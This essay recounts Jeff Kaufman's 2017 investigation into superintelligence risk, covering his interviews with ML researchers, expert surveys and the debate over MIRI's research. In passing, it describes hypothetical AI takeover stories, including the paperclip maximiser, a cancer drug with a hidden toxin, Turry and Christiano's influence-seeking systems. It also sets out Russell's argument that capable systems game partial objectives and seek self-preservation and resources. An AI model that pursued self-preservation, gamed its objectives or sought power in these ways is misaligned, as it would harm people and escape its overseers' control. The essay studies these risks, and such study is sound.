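# Jeff Kaufman's 2017 Superintelligence Risk Project and its conclusion

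## Why Kaufman looked into AI risk, and how he went about it

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer in Boston, carried out the Superintelligence Risk Project in the summer of 2017. Superintelligence risk, which Kaufman also calls AI risk, is the risk that AI smarter than humans escapes human control or pursues the wrong goals, with catastrophic results. Kaufman wanted to know whether reducing this risk deserved priority over other ways of doing good. He also wanted to know why the people who thought so disagreed so sharply with most researchers in machine learning (ML), the field that builds systems which learn from data or feedback instead of following hand-written rules. Kaufman's blog index lists eleven posts on the subject between 26 June and 27 July. In a concluding post on 15 September, he was not convinced either way about whether the risk should have high priority.

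Kaufman started looking into AI risk after Wave, a company building a mobile money system in East Africa, laid him off on 19 June. The next day, in *What's Next?*, Kaufman (2017) compared his options by asking how much better the world would be if he took each one. This is the usual question in effective altruism (EA), a movement he belongs to that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. His default was to go back to a large technology company and give away much of his pay, but he also considered working in AI. Many people he respected had come to see AI risk as the best use of the movement's efforts. He was "less convinced", but thought he should learn more before ruling it out.

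### The doubt he brought with him

Kaufman had already explained in public why he was unconvinced, in a talk at a 2015 EA conference that he wrote in the two hours before giving it. In *Why Global Poverty?*, Kaufman (2015) conceded that very few people were working on AI risk, which is normally a reason to think that one more person could help a lot. But he objected that people doing this work couldn't get feedback on whether it was helping. A charity that hands out bednets can run experiments to see whether they help. Someone who wants to make a future AI safe can reason that it must have certain properties and that certain theorems would help to secure them, and then prove those theorems. Mathematicians may even admire the results. But if the theorems were the wrong ones to prove, Kaufman said, "Everything will still seem like it's going well," because nothing would reveal the mistake.

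Kaufman (2022) explained in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* that he had mainly been criticising the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not AI safety as a whole. MIRI was known for theoretical work on how an AI should reason and decide. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed experimental work on existing learning systems, came out later, in 2016.

*On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*, a reply from early 2016, disputed the idea that a cause should be a low priority because it lacks feedback. It argued that people can reach true beliefs by reasoning before they observe anything, and that the founders of the Against Malaria Foundation had to commit to bednets before they saw them work. The comparison is a little generous to AI work, since those founders could check afterwards and change course, while the reply says there may be no second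 try with AI. Its stronger argument is that if nobody knows how to judge work on existential risk (risks such as human extinction), finding out how to judge it might be the most valuable thing to do. Kaufman came round to much the same view in his 2022 post, and his month of reading and interviews in 2017 was a small-scale attempt to find out how to judge such work.

### The worry: saying what we want

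In the concluding post of *Superintelligence Risk Project*, Kaufman (2017) presented the worry as beginning with the difficulty of specifying what people care about. He quoted a comment in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that many of the tasks that matter to humans are vague or take a very long time to play out, and that a sophisticated agent can game the simple measures that stand in for them.

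Kaufman's other quotation came from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that 1,200 universities use it. Russell argued that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

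Neither Russell nor Kaufman gives numbers for this, so the following example is invented. Suppose a program divides 12 hours of staff time a day in a nursing home among meals (m), medicines (d) and conversation (c), so that m + d + c = 12, and the residents' welfare is m × d × c. The best split is four hours for each, which gives a welfare of 64. But the programmer finds conversation hard to measure and writes the objective as m × d, which depends on only two of the three variables (k = 2, n = 3). The even split scores 16 on this objective, while six hours on meals, six on medicines and none on conversation scores 36. If the program chooses that split, the residents' welfare is 6 × 6 × 0 = 0.

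How much harm follows depends on how hard the program optimises. A weaker program that could move only one hour away from conversation would stop at 4.5, 4.5 and 3. Its score would rise to 20.25 while welfare fell from 64 to 60.75, a loss that might well go unnoticed. This fits Kaufman's remark that the problem is not yet a big one, because it is still hard to get AI systems to do anything at all, but that it could become one as they improve. Russell's "often" also allows for exceptions. If welfare had been the sum of the three quantities, moving hours around would not have reduced it. The argument applies when the neglected variable competes with the measured ones and more of the others cannot make up for its loss.

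Kaufman wrote that people who worry about this often demonstrate it with a two-player game. One player tries to state what the other should optimise for, and the other shows how single-mindedly pursuing that goal as described would produce a world nobody wanted.

Russell's fuller statement, which Grace (2017) reprinted in *Some survey results!*, includes the premise that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire resources, since both help with whatever task it has. This premise addresses the objection that a nursing home could switch its program off. Russell compared the outcome to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

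### Two groups, two conclusions

By mid-2017 Kaufman's EA circle was acting on this argument. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, ranked AI risk first on its list of global issues and was steering many people towards the field. On 26 June, in *Looking into AI Risk*, Kaufman contrasted this with the view of his many friends in machine learning, none of whom thought the problem was worth working on now. He called a disagreement on that scale "very strange, and kind of worrying".

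The word "now" matters because some readers accepted most of the case for concern but still saw no point in starting yet. Alexander described them in another essay that Kaufman planned to read. They compared AI risk to computer hacking, arguing that if Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them.

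Better evidence than the views of friends had just appeared. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading ML conferences of 2015, NIPS and ICML. Between May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) answered a survey that took about 12 minutes. To keep people with strong opinions from selecting themselves, the researchers offered money and revealed little about the subject in the invitation. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, recalled that it mentioned only "progress in the field". The respondents were somewhat less cited than a sample of non-respondents and had spent fewer years in research, but Grace and colleagues judged the differences small.

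The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave a 10% chance of this within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance of an extremely good one.

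Respondents also read Russell's argument. Seventy per cent said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 11% said the problem was not real. Grace summed up the results as broad support for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. That seems fair for the premises, but support for the conclusions seems more mixed. Nearly half of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, but 63% thought work on Russell's problem now was less valuable than work on other problems in the field, and that was the point on which Kaufman's friends differed from 80,000 Hours.

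Kaufman did not rely on the survey. In *Technical Distance to AGI*, posted on 11 July 2017, he complained that people answering such surveys were "giving pretty off-the-cuff answers without thinking very hard". The respondents' own reports only partly support him. A third said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive, but 39% said they had thought a lot or a great deal about it.

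The effects of wording are much stronger evidence for his view, because considered forecasts should not change so much with how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which ought to come no later than every task. The averaged answers put a 50% chance at 122 years, compared with 45 years for every task. The order of the question also mattered. Grace reported that people asked for the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% typically said 40 years from then, while people asked for the chance at 40 years typically said 30%.

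He also objected that the surveys were about time, when he wanted to know how many breakthroughs and how much more hardware separated current systems from AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can). More careful answers would not have solved this problem. If two researchers both predict AGI in 45 years, but one expects it to come from larger versions of existing systems and the other expects it to require ideas nobody has had, only the first has a strong reason to study the safety of today's systems.

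### The plan and the five questions

Kaufman's plan of 26 June was to read, talk to a lot of people and write things up. He thought he was well placed to do this because he was close to both groups and had a programmer's technical background and some free time. If he still thought AI risk was a poor place to work, he reasoned, he might persuade others in EA, and people on their way into the field could do something else. If he changed his mind, he might persuade some of his friends in machine learning, and he would have to consider working in the field himself, since some of the work was probably close to his skills. He acknowledged that he might not find the root of the disagreement, or might convince only himself.

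The reading list was heavily one-sided, with only two sceptical pieces among the 19 titles Kaufman eventually named. It included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the popular introduction on the website Wait But Why, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and essays by Christiano, Alexander and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kaufman later added work by others, including Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety work. The sceptical pieces were a 2016 talk by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, also called *Superintelligence*, and a later addition by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Ceglowski opened with the physicists at Los Alamos, who had asked whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire and could answer with confidence because they understood the laws involved. He then turned to the chain of premises that Bostrom's argument depends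 on.

Kaufman noticed the imbalance himself and asked his readers for pieces in which ML experts explained why they did not consider AI risk a high priority. Researchers rarely write essays about topics they think aren't worth their time, so he relied mostly on interviews for that side of the argument.

A week later he turned the reading into a larger project. By 3 July he had finished nearly all of the list by number of words but only about two thirds of it by number of pieces, *Superintelligence* being very long, and had spoken to one person in each camp. Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, gave five questions on which he thought the disagreement might turn:

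1. How likely is it that current approaches, with fairly simple extensions and a lot of scaling, are all that AGI needs?
2. How valuable is it to work on problems that are probably not the right ones? Trying to control current systems might teach researchers enough to leave them better prepared once they can see what AGI will look like.
3. How useful is a strong theoretical foundation, compared with knowing the technology well enough as an engineer to make it do things?
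4. How similar is all this to normal engineering, and how far will companies' wish for AI systems that do what they want take care of the problem?
5. As AGI gets closer, how likely is the ML community to take the risk seriously? Do its members think only that nobody can work on it productively yet, or that it will never be a real problem?

Most of these are about whether work done today can help. Only the fourth is directly about how likely things are to go wrong. There was already a hint about the fifth in the survey, where far more respondents doubted the value of working on Russell's problem now than denied that the problem was real. Kaufman revised the list within a week, after his first interviews.

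### A month's work

Kaufman expected to spend about a month on the project and applied for an EA grant to support it, but he ended up working on it for less time. He was travelling at the end of the first week. On 18 July, at the start of the third week, he reported in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (Kaufman, 2017) that he was seeing diminishing returns and planned to wrap up in a day or so. By then he had withdrawn the grant application, after reaching the phone interview stage.

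He had also found that he did not much like the work, which was isolated and called for a kind of thinking he enjoyed in moderation but not full time. Long conversations with a housemate, David Chudzicki, helped, but Kaufman was still doing most of the work alone. The next day Kaufman (2017), in *Thinking about going back to earning to give*, said he did not think he was a good fit for this kind of research, and in August he decided to return to Google. Job applications, house projects and a wait for one last set of conversation notes delayed the final write-up until September.

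Kaufman never published those notes, because his interview rules let each person choose between no write-up, an anonymous one and one under their own name. They could decide at any time, even after he had prepared a draft. In this case he revised the write-up with the interviewee until it reflected their views, and the interviewee then decided against publishing it in any form. The rule probably made it easier for people to speak freely. It also means that readers can see only the four conversations whose subjects agreed to publication, and cannot check how the others shaped his thinking.

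The concluding post thanks 15 people by name and several more who spoke to him anonymously. The 15 include Chudzicki, who was not an interviewee. Kaufman seems to have found people largely through his own network and his readers' suggestions; he did not draw a sample. Like the reading list, the names lean towards AI safety. Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Victoria Krakovna were all already doing research in the field. Michael Littman and Bryce Wiedenbeck, who both taught computer science, are the only sceptics from ML whose interviews he published under their names.

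## What researchers told him in July 2017, and why they disagreed

Kaufman's first published interview was with Dario Amodei, who belonged to both groups. Amodei was then a research scientist at OpenAI and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he built learning systems and also worried about where they might lead. Kaufman (2017) summarised Amodei's views on 4 July in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*.

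### Amodei: research on goals is falling behind

Amodei started from three things an intelligent system does: it makes predictions about its surroundings, acts on those predictions, and pursues complex goals. Researchers had worked mostly on prediction and action, which made sense because many hard problems have goals that are easy to state. A program that plays Go should win, and a program that reads handwriting should identify the letter. But in many other tasks, people could recognise a good solution but not write it down as a reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's behaviour and so defines its goal.

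In 2017 this mostly limited the jobs people could give to learning systems. Amodei worried that prediction and action might get far ahead of goals. AGI could then arrive when people had only just started to specify complex goals, and they might get them wrong for lack of practice. As in the nursing home example, a badly written objective does more harm as the program gets stronger. Amodei wanted researchers to prioritize work on goals right away so that it could keep up with the rest of the field.

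His own group was working on it. In a recent paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they had trained systems on several tasks by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. Asking about every pair would have taken far too much time, so the group also trained a model to predict the answers, and people then had to judge only the cases where the predictions were most uncertain. With this method, nobody has to write a formula for good performance, as long as people can recognise it. Kaufman called it only a step. It probably helps more with vague goals than with goals that take years to play out, since a short clip can't show long-term results.

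Amodei also wanted more work on transparency, or ways to understand how a system reaches its answers, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a system fail. In all these areas, he thought safety research should be worth doing as ordinary ML research, even for someone who did not care about the long term. That would give researchers an empirical feedback loop and make their work more likely to be useful later. Kaufman noted that this strongly matched his own 2015 complaint about safety work that nobody could check.

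Companies also want learning systems to work as intended, so Kaufman asked why anyone needed to do this work for altruistic reasons. Amodei replied that transparency and safety are difficult areas with some short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies will tend to underinvest in them. The field also had many more promising directions than researchers, and which ones people explored depended heavily on their own interests.

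How much this matters depends on how soon AGI comes. If AGI needs a lot more computing power or many new breakthroughs, work on goals will probably have time to catch up. Amodei thought the risk was much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling.

### Littman: too many breakthroughs away

Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University who works on machine learning, thought the field had much further to go. On 9 July, Kaufman (2017) reported in *Conversation with Michael Littman* that Littman expected people to build AGI eventually, though he wasn't certain. Littman thought it would probably take a long time, but when he called AGI far away, he mainly meant that much technical and conceptual work remained.

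Kaufman asked Littman about "prosaic AGI", which is AGI built with current techniques, mainly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), without discovering anything new about how intelligence works. Littman did not think this was possible. Working with deep learning had also made him less impressed by it. When he tried to replicate results, he often found that the systems did much worse unless several settings were all in just the right range.

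In a follow-up email, Littman objected to the idea that more raw computation would bring much more of whatever makes intelligence powerful. He thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence like the physical quantities that physicists successfully extrapolate, for example when they infer the structure of distant galaxies, because people so easily misread their own introspections about intelligence.

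Littman concluded that nobody could productively work on superintelligence risk yet, because AGI was far off and nobody knew anything about what it would look like. Distance alone would not be enough reason, since early work on a distant problem can still be useful. He had only skimmed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but he thought getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem. He was working on it himself, though he did not expect it to make AGI safer.

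Littman and Amodei approved of much of the same research, and both wanted researchers to test their ideas. Littman worried that the AI risk community was making deductions that were consistent with each other but that nobody checked against the world. He argued that if people can't tell whether something is progress, it probably isn't. He gave MIRI's work as an example, though he said he wasn't trying to single it out.

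Kaufman wanted to know whether prosaic AGI explained the whole disagreement, so he asked Littman what people should work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering on current technologies. Littman had trouble imagining this because it was so far from what he believed. He guessed that even then he would not count loss of control among the most urgent issues, but he was very unsure. His answer is weak evidence against the theory Kaufman put forward two days later, that the distance to AGI explained most of the dispute.

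### Three views and three questions

On 10 July, Kaufman (2017) described three main views in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*. He thought the most common view among ML researchers was that AGI is too far away for anyone to tell what it will be like or to make progress on its safety now. Many practitioners agreed. People with this view regarded ML-based safety work, which tries to make current learning systems safer or easier to understand, as good machine learning with no additional value for reducing superintelligence risk.

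People trying to build AGI were especially likely to see that work as valuable. ML researchers in general were less likely to, and few practitioners did. Some of its supporters thought AGI might come soon from systems similar to current ones. Others thought AGI was further off but expected most of what people learned from current systems to carry over.

The remaining view was that people can't make AGI safe until they properly understand intelligence itself, decision-making and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about things one could work out in principle but has not). Its supporters wanted a theoretical foundation for proving that an AGI was aligned, meaning it pursued the goals people intended. Kaufman associated this view mainly with MIRI and found it relatively popular in EA.

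These proportions were only his impressions after little more than a week. The first is consistent with the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which most respondents ranked work on Russell's problem below other work in the field.

Kaufman saw the most disagreement on three questions:

- Will AGI look like current systems? The more similar it is, the more of today's safety work will transfer. This seemed to be the main difference between people who thought it was too soon to start and people who wanted to make current systems safer.
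- Does progress require application? ML researchers doubted that anyone could get far with theory alone and apply it only much later, and this seemed to be their main reason for scepticism about MIRI's approach.
- Does safety require proof? Supporters of the theoretical approach doubted that people could trust a system merely because they had observed it doing the right sort of thing. This seemed to be their main reason for scepticism about ML-based safety work.

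These questions help explain why the dispute was so hard for outsiders to follow. Amodei and MIRI were both worried, unlike Littman, but Amodei agreed with Littman rather than MIRI on whether researchers must test their ideas in real systems.

Kaufman then went back to the five questions he had started with on 3 July. His question about whether current approaches would be enough for AGI was nearly the same as the new one about resemblance. He matched his question about theoretical foundations to the new one about proof, although it seems to fit the one about application at least as well. On whether to work on problems that are probably the wrong ones, he now suspected that people in EA were more comfortable with long odds. By this he meant chances of around 15%, not anything like Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. He also thought this was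 an open question, and that people disagreed widely about how much current work would transfer.

He dropped the other two. Amodei had convinced him that it was a mistake to ask how far companies would solve the problem through normal engineering. He also no longer thought people disagreed about whether the ML community would take the risk seriously as AGI got closer, because those who thought AGI was close generally took the risk seriously already, and many of them were working on it.

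Both decisions seem a little hasty. On companies, Kaufman had relied on one conversation with a safety researcher, and an interview later in July gave him a reason to reconsider. On the ML community, he was judging from the people who already believed AGI was close. They may not be typical, since some may have looked into how close it was because they were already worried.

### The technical-distance hypothesis

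Kaufman next tried to reduce the dispute among ML researchers to one quantity. In *Technical Distance to AGI*, on 11 July, Kaufman suggested that the largest part of it might be about how likely AGI was to come soon from systems that look a lot like current ones. He guessed that most of the people he had talked to would agree with two statements, though he had not yet asked any of them:

- If there were a 10% chance of current systems leading to AGI within ten years, questions like those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would be very important for safety.
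- If the chance were less than 1%, those questions would still be interesting and useful for today's systems, but they would not be altruistically important.

He did not say what follows if the chance is between 1% and 10%. Someone who put it at 4% could accept both statements and still not know whether the work deserved priority.

If the hypothesis had been right, the dispute would have been much easier to resolve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher put the chance at 20% and another at 0.5%. They would give opposite advice about safety work, but they would agree about what to do at any given probability, so evidence about how quickly the field was moving could bring them to agree. Kaufman planned to write back to everyone he had talked to and ask whether the two statements described their views, what chance they would give, and why.

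Bryce Wiedenbeck, a computer science professor who taught AI at Swarthmore College, seemed to fit the hypothesis well. Kaufman (2017) reported in *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* on 14 July that Wiedenbeck thought AGI was possible and could be a serious problem, but that nobody could productively work on it yet. Wiedenbeck had looked at *Concrete Problems* and the paper on learning from human preferences before they spoke. He thought both were good work for advancing machine learning but very unlikely to make AGI safer, because the systems that lead to AGI would look very different from current ones.

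One of Wiedenbeck's reasons concerned utility functions, which give each outcome a number according to how much someone prefers it. He saw much of the work on learning from humans as learning such functions. He said economists use them because they make the mathematics manageable, but that they describe actual human behaviour badly. He thought methods like this were very unlikely to lead to AGI, though he did not completely rule it out. His point is weaker as an argument that the work is irrelevant to safety, because if people build powerful systems on a poor model of what humans want, they will have the problem that Amodei was worried about.

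When Kaufman asked why AGI would look so different, they couldn't make progress. Wiedenbeck thought there were deep questions about what intelligence is, and that answering them would lead to very different sorts of ML systems. In Wiedenbeck's view, something like deep learning might solve specific problems in those systems but was unlikely to be a critical component. Kaufman remarked that it had become a common theme for people to have very different intuitions about how much technical work remained before AGI and whether today's work would transfer to it.

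Kaufman had hypothesized that ML researchers who thought people could work on AI risk now differed from those who thought they couldn't mainly in how far off they thought AGI was, in some combination of time and technical distance. On 18 July he called this hypothesis incorrect. He did not explain in the update what had changed his mind. He recommended Jacob Steinhardt's, Paul Christiano's and Amodei's comments on the original post.

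Kaufman's own posts suggest one way the hypothesis could fail. Some of the people he had described on 10 July thought AGI was further off but expected lessons from current systems to transfer. Someone like that could put the chance of AGI within ten years below 1% and still think ML-based safety work was important, which would contradict Kaufman's second statement. But in his September conclusion, Kaufman still judged the value of this work partly by how far away AGI was.

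### A researcher who expected neglected areas to catch up

Kaufman's last interview, described in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (Kaufman, 2017), was with a researcher at one of the main industry laboratories who asked to remain anonymous. The researcher was a friend from outside EA, so Kaufman considered the conversation closer to a random draw from researchers as a whole. One friend is a very small sample, but the researcher's argument was new to the project.

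The researcher thought that hardware and data were almost the only limits on progress in machine learning, and that people in the mid-1950s, given 2017's hardware and data, would have reached roughly the 2017 state of the field within ten to twenty years. The researcher's example was backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks with several layers. People knew how to do it decades before they had enough computing power to train useful networks.

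The researcher explained AlphaGo, the program that had recently beaten the best human Go players, in the same way. It looked like a sudden jump because people had said the problem was ten years away, and it was solved a couple of years later. The researcher thought it probably would have taken nearly ten years on academic budgets, but a company saw promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before.

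The researcher concluded that trying to influence where the field will be more than a few years ahead makes no sense, because if people neglect an area, faster hardware will leave it full of easy problems after a few years and it will quickly catch up. Kaufman noted that this counts against differential technology development, which is the attempt to speed up the parts of a field that are likely to make people safer relative to the other parts. Amodei was proposing this for research on goals.

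Kaufman thought the two researchers disagreed mainly about what fraction of the best research directions people pursue. If the fraction is high, someone will soon notice that a neglected area has become easy. If it is low, as Amodei believed, the area can stay neglected however good the hardware gets, because nobody happens to be interested in it. The other researcher's argument helps less the sooner AGI arrives, since even an area that catches up quickly needs a few years to do so. Amodei had accepted much the same point when he said that a long wait would probably allow more balanced progress.

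This interview also helps show why technical distance could not fully explain the disagreement. Littman thought AGI needed many conceptual breakthroughs and doubted that more computation would bring much more intelligence. The anonymous researcher thought ideas were hardly a constraint and that hardware and data drove nearly all progress. Despite these nearly opposite views, neither saw much point in working now on the safety of distant systems.

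### Catastrophe stories that seemed "kind of silly"

Some people simply could not picture what Kaufman was asking about. Those who did not think AI risk was a priority often wanted an example. Kaufman (2017) admitted in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* on 13 July that he had never seen one where he could say "yes, I see how that could happen". All the examples he knew seemed "kind of silly", and he listed five of them.

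Nick Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Kaufman was fairly sure Bostrom had not meant this to be realistic. In Luke Muehlhauser's version, the machine's goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it gets rid of humans because they might interfere. Four researchers, including Yudkowsky, had described a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its makers would be happy for it to rent computers, but not to fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere.

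The last two stories were longer. In one from 80,000 Hours, a pharmaceutical company gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. The algorithms produce a drug that works, and people everywhere take it for years. Then a timer hidden in the compound releases a toxin that kills them all before they are old enough to get cancer. On Wait But Why, the writer Tim Urban described Turry, a machine that a small company builds to practise handwriting a marketing note. The company connects it to the internet for an hour. A month later it kills everyone on Earth, then covers the planet with stacks of the note.

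Kaufman complained that a sceptic can always interrupt such stories to ask why anyone would do that, or why they wouldn't do something else, and that critics are then much less willing to engage. A sceptic might ask why a drug company would choose a goal that an early death satisfies, why nobody finds the timer in all those years, or how a handwriting machine learns to wipe out humanity in a month. The cancer story does illustrate Russell's argument, since the objective includes cancer but leaves out how long people live. It is much less convincing about how a company would get into that position.

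Kaufman wrote that it is very easy to give examples of what could happen with other existential risks and how bad it would be, and on 18 July he mentioned nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. This is probably because nuclear weapons and deadly diseases already exist, so a writer only has to explain how somebody comes to use them. Someone writing about superintelligence also has to invent the machine. Almost any detailed account will be wrong somewhere, which gives people a reason to stay abstract, but Kaufman's sceptics found the abstractions hard to take seriously.

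Kaufman asked for better examples, and suggested that somebody who took the risk seriously should put one together. Yudkowsky and Christiano replied, and Kaufman recommended both of their comments. Wei Dai, who writes regularly on the forum LessWrong, also replied, and shared the post there on 15 July in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)* (Dai, 2017), where he thought Yudkowsky's reply might be especially interesting. 80,000 Hours may already have been considering replacing one of the five stories, about cancer, when Kaufman posted. He had mentioned that story to someone called Owen, who later told him that he had talked to 80,000 Hours and that they might replace it.

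Christiano later wrote a fuller story, *What failure looks like*, with neither a paperclip machine nor a Turry. In one part, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe. In the other, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, until they dominate a system and it suddenly breaks down. The slow version is harder to challenge with Kaufman's questions, because companies and governments already pursue what they can measure, for ordinary reasons. It is also harder to picture than a nuclear war, because no single event marks when things went wrong.

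## What he concluded in September 2017

Kaufman finished the project without settling his original question. In his post of 15 September, he wrote that he was "not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized", but also not convinced that it shouldn't be.

His stated reason was that highly qualified researchers disagreed massively about how capable ML systems were, how capable they would soon become, and how people could influence their development. Some of the people he heard from thought things were overwhelmingly likely to go badly, and others overwhelmingly likely to go well. Kaufman believed somebody could understand these core questions better, but only with much deeper knowledge of ML than he had.

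He had firmer views on the research. He was pessimistic about MIRI's theoretical programme but thought ML-based safety work was useful, mostly for reasons other than its immediate results.

### The case for highly reliable agent design

MIRI called its programme highly reliable agent design, or agent foundations. Its researchers wanted a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Besides logical uncertainty, they studied how an agent should decide when other agents can predict its choices, and how it could reason reliably about agents with far more computing power than it has.

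Kaufman thought the best summary of the argument came from Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, gave it in five steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and in many plausible cases people will be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
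2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to give it catastrophically wrong goals.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, and the right way to avoid one is to start by working the description out.
5. None of this depends on predicting a particular failure. Fundamental understanding is valuable because it protects against problems nobody has thought of.

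Dewey agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He doubted that MIRI's work would prevent them, because he knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms to design or repair a real AI system. He put the chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help at about 20% if there was little other safety research, and about 10% once he allowed for alternatives such as training systems to reason in ways people approve of.

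The ML researchers Kaufman spoke to who knew of MIRI's approach generally shared Littman's more basic objection, that theory can't make progress without grounding in real systems. Mostly because of his experience with academic computer science papers, Kaufman was also very sceptical that theory could advance an engineering field except by consolidating what people already knew.

He also found Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of its first grant to MIRI reasonable. Open Philanthropy had asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review recent MIRI results. They mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

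This was not fully independent of Kaufman's interviews. The four advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, and Kaufman thanked the first three, along with Dewey, for helping with his project. A commenter on Dewey's post complained that all four advisers either had a background in ML or favoured ML-based approaches. Another replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and that nobody outside MIRI seemed to know its work better. Of the four, Christiano also tended to be the most optimistic about it.

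Research with a 10% chance of success can still be worth supporting. Dewey was excited to support some of MIRI's work at those odds, partly because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it.

### The reply from MIRI's side

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, commented on Dewey's post that the summary was decent, but he rephrased its third step to say that many mistakes that seem small early in the design can make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later.

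Soares did not expect AGI code to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe". He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, or make it misbehave in ways its developers could easily see. This complicates Kaufman's account of 10 July, which gave a demand for proof as the main reason MIRI's side distrusted ML-based safety work.

For examples of useful theory, Soares pointed to an earlier essay. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI 2015) argued that theorists have often worked out the foundations of a technology decades before it was built. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a calculating machine could not play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited computing power could play it perfectly by searching through all possible continuations. Deep Blue, which used shortcuts to beat the world champion, came 46 years later, but people who didn't understand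 this kind of search would not have been ready to write a practical program. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church likewise developed a theory of computation that proved useful once people had built computers.

This is the best answer to Kaufman's doubt, because these theorists did much more than consolidate what engineers already knew. MIRI also had an answer to Littman, who thought that work probably isn't progress if nobody can tell whether it is. MIRI argued that people may be unable to tell until they understand the problem formally. But the essay lists successes and leaves out the theories that led nowhere. A delay of 46 years would also be far too long if AGI were close.

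Another commenter on Dewey's post gave an example closer to Kaufman's own work. When several processes share the same data, programmers easily write code in which the processes corrupt the data or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets programmers state exactly what they want, for instance that a process asking for a resource will eventually get it. This makes only part of a design easier to get right, but it makes that part much easier. The example shows theory helping engineers, but it also fits the ML researchers' view, since people developed this logic to deal with a problem in real software.

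Some of the dispute may have come from confusion about what MIRI was promising. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments for the programme. They quoted Soares in support of "deconfusion", which holds that researchers need to become less confused about reasoning and agency, even if they never reach a precise theory. They read Dewey as doubting the more ambitious claim that a precise theory would help people build a safe AI. If they are right, some of Dewey's objections missed MIRI's main argument. But checking whether people have become less confused is even harder than checking whether a theory works, so Kaufman's 2015 complaint about feedback applies more strongly to deconfusion.

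Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI a month after Kaufman's conclusion. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), dated 16 October, it recommended $3.75 million over three years. It explained that an outstanding ML researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, which deals with logical uncertainty. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. The influence of that one review suggests that there was little good evidence when Kaufman formed his view.

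### Yudkowsky's reputation

Many of the ML researchers Kaufman talked to did not know that anyone was trying to reduce superintelligence risk. Those who did mostly associated the effort with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, posted on 27 July, Kaufman (2017) described one researcher whose very negative opinion of Yudkowsky extended to everything that seemed connected with him, including EA.

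The researcher's example was *So you want to be a seed AI programmer*, a 2003 recruitment page that the researcher thought was clearly written by a crank. Kaufman at first took it for a parody. Yudkowsky, who was 24 when he wrote it, said in it that he was tempted to say "a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", and that he had written much of the page to scare people away. Kaufman asked him whether he would now retract it or saw it as a scientist sees an old paper that the field has moved past. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper.

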